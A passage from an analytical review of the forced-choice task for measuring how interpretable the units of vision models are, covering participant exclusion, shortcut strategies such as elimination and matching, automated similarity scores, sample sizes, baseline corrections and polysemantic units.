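| Borowski and colleagues, Experiment II | practice trials, no pass mark | 32, no pass mark | no limit per trial | no rule | all 23 people |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, repeat of the original task | two trials, no pass mark | 2 of 3 correct | 90 to 600 seconds, at least 15 on the instructions | both positions chosen at least once | most people |
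| *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* | all correct within three attempts | 4 of 5 correct | 135 to 2,500 seconds, at least 15 on the instructions | same position in at most 90% of trials | 57% of responses |
| Colin and colleagues, clicking and describing tasks | 4 of 6 correct | 4 of 4 correct | within three standard deviations of the average | no rule | 377 of about 440 people |

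The practice rule in the third row comes from the appendix of the nine-model study. The main text allows only two attempts.

Requiring at least two of three catch trials to be right stops only half of the participants who guess. If the rule is at least four of five, 19 per cent of guessers pass. If they must also get five practice trials right within three attempts, and learn nothing from the failed ones, fewer than 2 per cent pass both tests. The time limit is more lenient, since it allows a session of 40 main trials, five catch trials and at least five practice trials to take as little as 135 seconds, or 2.7 seconds per trial if reading the instructions takes no time. The practice and catch trials are therefore the main protection in the nine-model study.

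### What do the rejections do to the scores?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected 133,310 responses and rejected 57,310 of them (43 per cent), leaving 76,000 that passed every check. They rejected 10,570 only because a technical problem had let workers take part more than once, which has nothing to do with the workers' attention or ability. Without these responses, the rejection rate is 38 per cent, which is still high for workers with near-perfect approval records.

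Some of the rejected workers were probably clicking at random, and including them would only have added noise. Others may have been trying but found the task hard. The rules don't separate these two groups, partly because the catch trials changed when the experiment moved online. The laboratory catch trials used copied images, which anyone paying attention could spot, but those in the nine-model study used "obvious, hand-picked stimuli". If these were ordinary trials with easy units, passing them takes some skill at the task as well as attention.

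An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone pays attention, but half the workers get 90 per cent of easy trials and 85 per cent of main trials right, while the other half get 70 and 65 per cent. The average score on the main trials is 75 per cent. Again assuming that people learn nothing between attempts, about 86 per cent of the stronger workers and only 22 per cent of the weaker ones pass the rules for practice and catch trials. The average among those who remain is 81 per cent, six points higher, even though none of the workers removed were careless.

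The real effect could be larger or smaller, but the selection almost certainly raises the scores. A result of about 80 per cent with photographs therefore describes experienced crowd workers from six countries who can already do easy versions of the task, not people in general. The selection is acceptable and even useful for the first study's original aim of estimating the most that reference images can convey. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether the public could make sense of a network's units from such images.

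Comparisons within the study are less affected, because every model had the same rules and any inflation should be similar for all of them. The comparison between photographs and synthetic images may be an exception. If the practice and catch trials used the same kind of reference as the main trials, they may have been harder to pass with synthetic images. The participants who remained in that condition would then be more able on average, and the measured advantage of photographs would be too small.

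Researchers can check this because the public dataset includes the rejected responses. They could compare rejection rates between conditions and see how the scores change as each rule is relaxed. If people who failed only the catch trials scored well above 50 per cent on the main trials, the rules removed both people who were doing the task and people who weren't.

### The 2026 study on Prolific

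Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and kept 377 of them. All were native English speakers who reported no visual impairments and used a laptop or desktop computer. They earned $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, or about $16 an hour, close to the $15 that the Mechanical Turk studies aimed for.

The much lower rejection rate on Prolific doesn't prove that its participants are more careful. The 377 people there did the clicking and describing tasks instead of the forced choice, so failing a practice trial means something different. The pass mark for practice was also lower, at four of six, although the rule for catch trials was stricter.

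The time rule was probably lenient too, because completion times vary so much that three standard deviations below the average can be less than zero. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with partly covered photographs, workers in the conditions with reference images took 397 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 146. The lower limit would have been −41 seconds, so the rule could not have excluded anyone for rushing. If times on Prolific varied as much relative to their average, the rule could remove only people who took unusually long.

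Researchers could test this directly by giving laboratory participants and workers on both platforms the same forced-choice trials, practice and feedback, and publishing the scores before and after exclusions. Until someone does, it will be hard to tell how much of a difference between two studies comes from their participants.

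## Can people choose correctly without understanding the unit?

Participants score a point for clicking the query image with the higher activation, whatever their reason. Anyone who spots a difference between the queries that also separates the two groups of reference images will choose correctly, even if they have the wrong idea about the unit or no idea at all.

Understanding a unit means knowing what it responds to well enough to predict its response even when the things that usually appear alongside are missing. For example, someone who understands a feather detector can predict that a feather boa on a kitchen table will activate it. Someone who has only noticed that the reference photographs have blue skies can't predict this, but may get the same score in the standard task.

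### Three ways to be right for the wrong reason

Participants can choose correctly by matching colour or texture, without understanding the unit. Suppose a unit responds to thin crossing lines, and its nine maximally activating photographs all show ships' rigging against a blue sky. One query shows a crane against a blue sky and the other shows a brown carpet. A participant who matches by colour will correctly pick the crane. The same participant would wrongly choose an empty blue sky over a grey photograph of a spider's web, but they will see such a pair only if the extremes of the ranking happen to contain one.

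Participants can also choose correctly by matching the subject of the picture. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. Its maximally activating photographs will show fish, and its minimally activating ones will show something else, such as dogs. If the queries are a fish and a dog, the participant can pick the fish without looking at its scales. They might then conclude that the unit detects fish, and wrongly expect it to respond to a smooth-skinned eel.

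Participants who use elimination don't need the maximally activating images. In 2026, Colin and colleagues illustrated this with a trial from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* in which the minimally activating photographs show corn. A participant who can't tell what the maximally activating photographs have in common can still choose correctly by deciding which query belongs with the corn and clicking the other one. The 2024 study shows a similar trial with monkeys instead of corn.

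The people who developed the task know that it can be solved by elimination. In their 2024 paper on automated scoring, Zimmermann and colleagues describe solving a trial by recognising either the common pattern of the maximally activating images in one query or the common pattern of the minimally activating images in the other. They treat the two strategies as equally good. The disagreement is therefore about what can be concluded about the unit from a score obtained by elimination.

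### The control experiment

In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested whether elimination works in practice. They used two networks from the nine-model comparison, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and replaced the nine maximally activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. The minimally activating images stayed the same. In the altered corn trial, for example, the corn was still on the left, but the pictures on the right were uninformative. Participants still had to say which query had the target feature.

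Colin and colleagues reasoned that if the task measured only how well people understand a feature, participants should now score 50 per cent. Participants scored higher than that for both networks. The last column gives scores from the original task, which different people completed as part of the nine-model comparison.

| Network | Participants | Answers | Correct without informative maximal images | 95% confidence interval | Correct in the original task |
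|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

The result for ResNet-50 is solid (p < .001). The evidence for ViT-B/32 is weaker than a p-value of .001 would normally indicate, because the test treats all 1,840 answers as independent, although each person gave 40 of them and many must concern the same units. If the trials covered 80 units, as in the nine-model comparison, and the units' true scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the interval for ViT-B/32 would extend down to about 50 per cent, while the interval for ResNet-50 would remain well above 50 per cent.

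Elimination is the obvious explanation, since the minimally activating images were the only informative references left. But the experiment had no condition without references, so we can't rule out that the query images alone helped participants choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues found scores close to chance without references, but for a different network. Testing ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 without references would be an easy way to settle this.

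If people settle some trials by elimination and guess in the rest, the scores of 60.0 and 53.6 per cent mean that they settled 20 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and about 7 per cent for ViT-B/32. By the same calculation, the original scores of 83 and 80 per cent mean that people knew the answer by some means in 66 and 60 per cent of trials.

Elimination could account for anywhere from 0 to 20 of those 66 percentage points in ResNet-50, because a trial can be solved in two ways. In the trial with fish and dogs, a participant can match the fish or rule out the dog, so taking away either group of references would leave the answer available. Elimination adds nothing to the original score if every trial that people can solve by elimination is like this one, and adds the full 20 points if none of them is.

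The 20 per cent may also understate how often elimination is possible. Participants who took the right-hand pictures seriously would have looked for a pattern that wasn't there, and some may have chosen a query because it happened to resemble those pictures instead of ruling one out. Someone told in advance to ignore the right-hand side might do better. So the control experiment shows that people use elimination when they have nothing else, but not how much they rely on it in an ordinary trial.

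The experiment also leaves open how much matching contributes, because it removed the maximally activating images and so can't show how people use them. Those images raised the score for ResNet-50 by 23 percentage points. This gain could come from understanding the unit, from matching skies and fish, or from both.

Other data show that people can score well without elimination. In the first study by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw a single maximally activating photograph and no minimally activating images were right in 73 per cent of trials. The reverse of the 2026 control would measure the role of elimination more directly, by keeping the nine maximally activating images and replacing the minimally activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking. If scores stayed near 83 per cent, elimination would matter little in the ordinary task.

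### A program that only compares pictures

The best evidence on matching comes from replacing the participants with a program that only measures how similar the pictures look. The program forms no hypothesis about the unit and has no access to the network that contains it.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built a simple program to choose whichever query image most closely resembles any one of the nine maximally activating images. It ignores the minimally activating images, so it can't rule out a query for resembling them. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which runs two images through a trained network and compares the resulting feature maps at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgments.

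Klindt and colleagues then checked how well the program's choices matched those of participants in the nine-model comparison, using the trials for ResNet-50. They measured agreement by AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 if the program's choices predict people's choices no better than chance and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The AUC reached 0.71 for early layers and was lower for later ones. They call this a good first proxy with room for improvement. People may match pictures by subject in later layers, which would explain the decline, because LPIPS captures subject less well than texture and local structure.

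Klindt and colleagues also ran the test with cruder measures, on a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures from ten categories. One program used only the average colour of each picture (three numbers), and another used only its category label. With both, accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, much as it does for people. The paper shows these scores only in charts, but the fall implies that average colour and category each carried some information about the extreme queries. The paper also notes that the program's accuracy for a unit was often at ceiling, so it could not distinguish good units from better ones.

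Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed the idea further in the 2024 paper on automated scoring, which first appeared at a workshop under the title *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses both groups of references. Let q⁺ be the strongly activating query, q⁻ the weakly activating one, E⁺ the nine maximally activating images and E⁻ the nine minimally activating ones. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and the images in a group. The program computes

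D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)].

The first bracket is large if the strongly activating query looks more like the maximal images than the minimal ones, and the second is small if the weakly activating query doesn't. A standard S-shaped function converts D into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's *machine interpretability score* is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

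Regrouping the four terms, which the paper doesn't do, shows how the program combines the strategies:

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)].

The first bracket is pure matching, since it compares how similar the two queries are to the maximal images, and the second is pure elimination, since it compares how similar they are to the minimal ones. The program gives the brackets equal weight. Suppose the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.45 to the maximal images and 0.20 to the minimal ones, while the weakly activating query has 0.30 and 0.35. Matching and elimination then contribute 0.15 each, so D is 0.30.

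One free parameter, α, sets how quickly the probability rises with D. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted it to the human scores of a random 5 per cent of the tested units, about 38 of 767, and obtained 0.16. The printed formula multiplies D by α, which would cap the probability at 0.65, but the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the program presumably divides by α instead. In the example above, dividing gives a probability of 0.87 with both brackets and 0.72 with matching alone.

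This version measures similarity with DreamSim, which compares how several modern vision models represent two pictures. Its developers adjusted those representations to agree with people's judgments of which pictures look alike. With DreamSim, the program's scores for units correlated with the human scores at 0.80. The human scores are noisy because each rests on only about 30 answers. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate from simulated answers that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82, so the program predicts people's scores about as well as the existing data can show.

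For single units, the choice of measure matters a great deal. LPIPS reached a correlation of only about 0.5, and DISTS, another older measure, reached 0.70. All three measures had correlations of about 0.98 for averages over whole models, so a high correlation between averages is weak evidence of a high correlation for single units. With synthetic references, the correlation between model averages was 0.95.

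The researchers also used the program to make predictions before any human had seen the units. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they searched all the untested units and took the 42 with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The average machine score was 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. They ran the usual forced-choice task with 236 people on Mechanical Turk. People did best on the high groups and worst on the low groups, with randomly chosen units in between. Their scores were close to the predicted ones, and the correlation between machine and human scores across these new units was 0.85.

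### What does the program's success imply?

A program that averages similarities can get nearly every trial right for many units, and a person could do the same by eye, so a high score in the task doesn't require a hypothesis about the unit. An experimenter who knows only that participants scored 95 per cent on a unit can't tell whether any of them could have said what the unit responds to.

The correlation is weaker evidence about how people reach their answers. A participant who works out that a unit responds to feathers will also find the task easiest when the nine references show feathers clearly, and units with such clear references tend to be the ones whose references DreamSim rates as most similar. Matching and understanding therefore predict much the same ranking of units. The experiment with high-scoring and low-scoring units doesn't distinguish between them either, for the same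 reason.

DreamSim also measures much more than colour. It draws on models that have learned about objects and scenes, and its developers fitted it to human judgments. It may rate two photographs of birds as similar partly because both show feathers. The drop from 0.80 to 0.5 with LPIPS suggests that people are helped by a fairly rich kind of resemblance. The 2024 results therefore do not show that participants just compare colours.

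Single trials in which the wrong query is more similar to the references would be more informative. People who choose the wrong query along with the program are probably matching, while those who choose correctly must be using something that the similarity measure misses, such as a small detail that all nine references share. The 2024 paper compares scores averaged over a unit's trials, which hides such cases. Klindt and colleagues did compare individual choices, and their modest AUC shows that people often chose differently from the program. But LPIPS is a poor measure of similarity, so this is only weak evidence about whether people were matching in some better way.

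Researchers could run this analysis with DreamSim on the public dataset from the nine-model comparison. They could also fit separate weights to the matching and elimination brackets and see which predicts people's choices better. This would estimate how much elimination contributes in ordinary trials, which the 2026 control experiment couldn't do.

### Taking away the subject as a clue

In a 2024 study, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tried to block one shortcut directly. They ran three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom completed them successfully. Experiment I followed the usual procedure with units from ResNet-50. Looking through its trials, the researchers noticed that people could solve many of them by sorting the pictures into categories, as in the trial with the monkeys. They therefore added a control in Experiment II, which also used ResNet-50, and kept it in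 Experiment III, which used an older convolutional network called VGG16.

The control changes the minimally activating references to show the same kinds of thing as the maximally activating ones. For each trial, the researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the nine maximally activating photographs. They then searched the 400 photographs that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. When they couldn't find enough, they moved up WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from specific to general, and searched again with a broader category. For instance, the four steps up from "beagle" are "hound", "hunting dog", "dog" and "canine". After at most four rounds, they had suitable images for every unit except one, which they dropped.

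When both sides of the screen show fish, participants can't tell the two groups apart by category and have to notice that one group has visible scales. If people had relied heavily on categories in Experiment I, their scores should have fallen sharply in Experiment II.

Accuracy hardly changed with the control. For single units, it went from 78.8 ± 1.5% to 76.2 ± 1.6% (95% confidence intervals). For dictionary elements, which are combinations of units that an algorithm extracts from a layer's activations, it went from 83.5 ± 1.4% to 85.1 ± 1.4%. If the two experiments are treated as independent samples, the fall for single units is roughly 2.3 standard errors and the rise for dictionary elements roughly 1.6, so the fall is probably real but small. Experiment III can't add to this comparison because the study didn't test VGG16 without the control.

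One reading is that people had never relied much on the subject of the pictures. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and judged that their control was only partly successful, and there are several reasons to agree.

The search covered too few photographs to find many matches within the same category. The validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so 400 photographs contain 0.4 per category on average. A unit that responds strongly to fish will have even fewer fish among the images that activate it least. Most matches must therefore have come from broader categories, and participants can still easily tell the two sides apart in a trial with terriers on one side and wolves on the other.

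The description of the control also mentions only the nine references, not the queries. If the weakly activating query still came from another category, a participant could choose correctly by matching subjects. For example, if the references on both sides showed fish and the two queries were a fish and a dog, the fish would be the obvious choice. The control would then have prevented elimination by subject but not matching by subject.

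A third possibility is that the control removed one clue and supplied a better one. When nine fish with visible scales appear beside nine fish without them, the two groups differ in little except the scales, so the contrast is much clearer than between nine fish and nine dogs. People who had been sorting by category may have lost points, while people who were looking for a pattern gained some. This could explain why scores rose slightly for dictionary elements, which tend to have more coherent images. If so, participants were choosing differently even though the average scores barely changed, and the new scores may be better evidence of understanding than the old ones.

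The control also drew its minimal references from the 400 photographs that activated the unit least, while Experiment I drew them from the lowest 20. The contrast in activation was therefore smaller in Experiment II, which should have made the task harder, if it had any effect, so it can't explain why the scores held up.

### Are the shortcuts really shortcuts?

Defenders of the task can reply that a person who eliminates the corn has learned something true. Corn activates the unit least, and a complete account of the unit would include this. The first study had good reason to recommend showing minimally activating images, and Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which negative examples helped people understand a set of data. On this view, the 60 per cent in the control experiment measures partial knowledge, and there is no reason to expect 50 per cent.

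People who choose by elimination do know something about the unit, so it is fair to object to calling this cheating, but their knowledge is very limited. Knowing that corn lowers the activation doesn't help with two photographs that contain no corn, and almost all photographs contain none. It helps in the task because the weakly activating query always comes from the same end of the ranking as the minimal references. Outside the task, there is no guarantee that one of the two pictures will be of the kind that lowers the activation.

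What counts as rejection also depends on where researchers measure the activation. If they measure it before the network sets negative values to zero, corn may push the value far down. This reflects the unit's weights but may make no difference to later layers. The 2024 study measured activations after that step, so its minimally activating images are those that activate the unit little or not at all. A person can learn what those images show and still know little about what the unit detects.

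Participants who choose by matching colour or texture may still understand the unit. If a unit responds to orange, a participant who picks the more orange picture has understood it perfectly, and the same is true of a unit that responds to fine vertical stripes. Matching is a mistake only if the unit responds to something else that happens to go with that colour or texture. Many units in early layers do respond to simple colours and textures, which may partly explain the agreement that Klindt and colleagues found in the early layers of ResNet-50.

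In their 2024 paper on automated scoring, Zimmermann and colleagues computed machine scores for an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. The average score was already above chance, and the extreme images suggested that the units depended strongly on colour. During the first pass through the training data, the score rose to about 0.93, then declined slowly as the network got better at classifying pictures. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret.

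The untrained network can support either answer. A participant who matched colours would be right about what its units respond to. But those units do nothing useful, and few people would say that scoring well on them means understanding how a vision model works. A high score shows at most that a unit's extreme images have something visible in common. It doesn't show that this property is interesting or that the network uses it.

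Subject matching is harder to defend in the same way, because a photograph's subject appears together with many other features. In the standard task, a unit that responds to fish and one that responds to scales can produce the same references, queries and score, so a participant who thinks both respond to fish can do equally well on each while being wrong about the second. Telling the units apart requires pictures of scales without fish and of fish without scales, and few of either may appear among the highest- and lowest-ranked images in a set of ordinary photographs.

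Another defence is that a test that rewards noticing a resemblance measures something that matters in practice. People who study networks look at a unit's top photographs, notice what they have in common and expect new photographs with the same property to activate the unit. Colin and colleagues (2024) similarly define "interpretability" as visual coherence, meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in the maximally activating images and generalise it to new ones. Under this definition, a participant who matches the pictures by their common pattern is doing what the test asks, although one who eliminates the corn still isn't.

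A stronger claim is that a unit is interpretable if people can tell the images that activate it from those that don't, even if they can't describe the difference. People can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say what makes it distinctive, and it would be odd to deny that they know it. This kind of recognition may explain some of the correct answers that surprised Borowski and colleagues, but participants may also have used an accidental resemblance that the researchers had overlooked, and a correct answer fits both explanations equally well.

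The appeal to practice is limited, though, because researchers usually go on to name the unit, as in "curve detector", and rely on that name to explain how the network reaches its decisions. The name is meant to describe how the unit responds to all inputs, including those in the middle of the ranking and those that nobody has looked at. Matching photographs from the same extreme doesn't test whether the description holds that widely, and the sharp fall in scores with less extreme queries suggests that it often wouldn't. If researchers form their interpretations the way participants answer trials, the forced-choice scores are realistic, but the interpretations may be no better founded than the participants' answers.

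### Good predictions without a guarantee

Even a participant who has found the right pattern has evidence only about the images in the trials. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues make a related point about feature visualization in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They built networks in which the synthetic images for a unit show an arbitrary pattern they chose, while the unit still responds to photographs as before. They also proved that feature visualization can be reliable only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

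This is consistent with the forced-choice results, in which synthetic images helped people choose between two photographs for certain units in certain ordinary networks. In the first study, people who saw synthetic references predicted activations far better than chance. The proof shows that nobody can guarantee, for an arbitrary network, that a synthetic image reveals how a unit treats other inputs. The method can therefore work for most of the units tested without any guarantee that it will work for another.

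A participant shown the planted patterns from the manipulated networks as references would have no useful information about the photographs and should score about 50 per cent, but could not tell from the pictures that anything was wrong. Finding out would require checking predictions against the unit's real activations, which the forced-choice task does one unit at a time.

Natural exemplars are harder to fake, because the photographs produce the high activations they are selected for. But they don't guarantee that a participant who chooses correctly understands the unit. A participant who sees nine photographs of fish and guesses that the unit responds to scales may answer every query in the experiment correctly and still wrongly expect it to respond to a pine cone.

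## Can scores be compared between models and between kinds of unit?

Scores that overstate how well people understand units can still be useful for ranking units or models, as long as they overstate all of them by about the same amount. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel), the largest study to use the forced-choice task, depends on this. It compared nine image models to find out whether larger models and larger training sets make single units easier to interpret.

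### Nine models with similar scores

The researchers had two reasons to expect scale to help. Models trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, so they may rely on features that people notice. Larger models also have more units, so each feature might have its own unit instead of sharing one with other features.

The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are convolutional networks that differ in width and depth, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32 have the same architectures as two of the others, but were first trained on the much larger LAION dataset. The ninth model, Robust ResNet-50, was trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to mislead a network. Earlier work suggested that this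 kind of training improves feature visualizations.

With natural exemplars, participants scored about 80 per cent on all nine models. Most differences between pairs of models were not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons. Participants scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 than on GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the set. The models' accuracy at labelling ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but had no visible relation to participants' scores.

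Scores varied much more between individual units than between model averages. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tried to predict the unit scores from the units' activations, since a unit might be easier to interpret if it responds at one clear spot in the picture or responds only rarely. Neither property predicted the scores well.

A model's average score also depends on which units the researchers sampled. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, which would otherwise have dominated the sample. They also sampled different kinds of layer in different models. In GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each Inception module, and in the transformers only the feedforward layers, which process each patch of the picture separately.

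This matters most for the two CLIP models, whose scores were strongly related to layer depth. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. A study that tested only late layers could therefore rank the CLIP models higher than a study that averaged over all layers.

### What size of difference could the study detect?

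Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot in which they and other members of their laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50. The two models' scores differed by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers decided that a difference of at least 10 points would be practically relevant. This threshold is a judgement and is fairly demanding, since 10 points is a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

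They then calculated how many units they would need to detect such a difference. A standard approximation for the number of units per model is

U ≈ 2 · ((z₁ + z₂) · s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between units and d is the difference to be detected. The value of z₁ depends on how often the test may report a difference that isn't there, and z₂ on how often it should find one that is. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose 1 per cent and 95 per cent, which give 2.58 and 1.64. With s = 15 and d = 10, the formula gives about 80 units. They used a test based on ranks, which doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed but needs a slightly larger sample, and their software put the requirement at 86.

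Thirty answers per unit keep the standard error of a unit's score below 0.1. The researchers wanted each participant to do 40 main trials without seeing the same unit twice. With 86 units they would have needed 86 × 30 / 40 = 64.5 participants, so they reduced the number of units to 84. This required exactly 63 participants and gave 2,520 answers for each model and kind of reference.

If the units' scores vary as much as they did in the pilot, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of 15 × √(2/84), or about 2.3 points. Two equally interpretable models could easily have averages 3 or 4 points apart. The study is good evidence against differences much larger than 10 points, but it can't rank models whose averages are only a few points apart.

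The published dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers 767 units, 11 more than nine times 84. The extra units may come from the experiment with less extreme query images, which didn't use the same units at every level.

### More units or more answers per unit?

A researcher who can afford 2,520 answers could test 84 units thirty times each or 840 units three times each. If the aim is a score for the whole model, the second plan is better. The variance of a model's average score is roughly

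T² / U + W / (U · n),

where T is the standard deviation of the units' true scores, U is the number of units, n is the number of answers per unit, and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the units. The second term depends only on the total number of answers, U · n, so for a fixed budget only the first term can change, and it shrinks as the number of units grows. Suppose T is 13 points, which is about what remains of the pilot's 15 after removing the noise from having thirty answers per unit. The standard error for one model is then 1.6 points with 84 units, 0.9 with 840, and 0.8 with 2,520 units tested once each.

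In 2026, Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from data. They collected judgements on 80 units of DINOv2, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these results to see how much the average varied. With 30 randomly chosen units, the average had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With all 80 units but only three answers per unit, all about the same set of images, the standard deviation was 2.8 points. They therefore spread the budget of their main experiment over as many features as possible.

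The second design is at a disadvantage in that comparison because it uses far fewer answers. If the full data contain about thirty answers per unit, as in the 2023 study, the first design uses 900 answers for its 30 units, while the second uses only 240, three for each of 80 units. Another design in the same analysis allows a fairer comparison because it uses 800 answers, one to each of ten image sets for each of the 80 units. Its standard deviation was only 0.8 points.

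The analysis also makes small samples look more reliable than they are. The average over 60 units had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, but those 60 were drawn from the same 80 units that supplied the reference score. The published figures for 10 and 30 units imply that the units' scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points. An average over 60 newly drawn units would then have a standard error of about 1.3 points, about twice the published figure.

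Researchers who test each unit only once or twice learn almost nothing about any particular unit, so their data would be of little use for checking whether a computer program can predict which units people find hard. They also need a lot of computation when the references are synthetic, because they have to generate images for every unit. Even with photographs, according to Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units thirty times each would cost about $25,000, twice as much as their whole nine-model study.

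The automated score that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2024 avoids these costs. They computed it for more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have lower scores. In the human data on nine models, this decline had appeared only with synthetic references. Sampling error is no longer a concern with so many units, but a program computes the score by comparing pictures, so differences between models may partly reflect how alike their reference images look.

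### Do unequal baselines reverse the ranking?

The 2026 control experiment showed that participants can score above 50 per cent even when the maximally activating references give them almost no information. Colin and colleagues argue that raw scores therefore can't be compared between models, because this advantage differs from one model to another. For ResNet-50, participants scored 83.0 per cent in the original experiment and 60.0 in the control, a difference of 23.0 points. For ViT-B/32, they scored 80.0 and 53.6, a difference of 26.4 points (the paper gives 27). Colin and colleagues conclude that subtracting the control scores reverses the ranking.

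The answer depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The table shows two alternatives to subtracting it. All values in the table except the raw scores are calculated from the published percentages.

| Way of comparing | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% | ResNet-50, barely |
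| Difference in d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 | ViT-B/32, barely |

Subtracting the baseline is flawed because it gives models with lower baselines a higher maximum score. If participants made no mistakes on either model, ResNet-50 would get 100 − 60.0 = 40 points and ViT-B/32 would get 100 − 53.6 = 46.4.

Dividing by that room solves this problem. For ResNet-50, 23.0 / 40.0 is 57.5 per cent, and for ViT-B/32, 26.4 / 46.4 is 56.9 per cent. We can also derive this rule from a simple account of the task. Suppose people can settle a share e of the trials without the maximally activating images. The maximally activating images allow them to settle a share m of the remaining trials, and they guess in the rest. The error rate is then (1 − e) / 2 in the control and (1 − e)(1 − m) / 2 in the original task. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 − m, so

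m = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This assumes that the maximally activating images help equally often whether or not a trial could also be solved without them. That may be false, since a trial with a clear contrast is probably easy with or without them. The d′ correction makes different assumptions and puts the transformer very slightly ahead. Both corrections are plausible, but they favor different models by negligible margins, so the sensible conclusion is that the models are tied.

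They were also nearly tied before the correction. The gap was 3 points, less than a third of the 10 points that the 2023 study was designed to detect. The 3.4-point lead after subtraction is no more certain, because each baseline has its own sampling error of at least 1 point.

Differences between studies can be larger than this. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), the first version of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, set out to reuse the 80 ResNet-50 units it attributes to the nine-model study, replacing some with close equivalents in the next layer. In the revised version, participants scored 78.8 ± 1.5% on these units, compared with 83.0 ± 2.0% in the earlier study, a figure the researchers read off a chart. They consider this a successful replication, which is fair if the question is whether people can do the task. But the same network scored about 4 points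 lower when a different group ran the experiment with other photographs, other participants and more lenient exclusion rules. A score from one study is therefore a poor baseline for a score from another.

Colin and colleagues are still right that unequal baselines are a problem. A 6-point difference between two baselines is large compared with most differences between the nine models, and nobody has measured the other seven models' baselines this way. To rank models with the forced-choice task, researchers would have to measure every model's baseline with the same units and the same pool of participants.

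### Why single units may be the wrong thing to test

All of these comparisons assume that a model uses single units to represent features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel defend this assumption by pointing out that people do better than chance, but they admit that this doesn't rule out other ways of encoding features.

Polysemantic units are one reason to doubt that scores can be compared between models and between kinds of unit. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, distinguishes polysemanticity from distributed representation and superposition. A feature has a *distributed representation* if it corresponds to a combination of units. A layer is in *superposition* if it represents more features than it has units. Studying a single unit can show that it is polysemantic, and studying a single feature can show that it is distributed, but showing superposition requires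 finding more features than the layer has units.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and represents stripes and dots. Let s be the amount of stripes in a picture and d the amount of dots. The layer could give each feature its own unit, or the first unit could compute s + d and the second s − d. In the second case, the first unit's top photographs would be a mixture of striped and dotted things, and a participant who saw mostly stripes among the references could miss a dotted query. The layer has still lost no information, because half the sum of the two activations is s and half their difference is d. The first unit is polysemantic and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition, because the layer doesn't represent more features than it has units.

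If the layer also had to represent checks, it would be in superposition, and no calculation could recover all three amounts exactly in every case. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in small artificial networks and finds that features in superposition interfere with each other when they occur together. If features rarely occur together, a network can still work well with a great deal of superposition. According to the same paper, training encourages a network to give features their own units only if something makes the units special. One operation that does this is setting each unit's negative values to zero, because it acts on every unit separately.

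In the stripes-and-dots layer, people would probably still score above 50 per cent on the first unit, because its references would include both striped and dotted pictures. Scores above chance are therefore only weak evidence that units should be tested one at a time. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may represent recognisable features in combinations of units that the experiment never tested.

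### Looking for better directions

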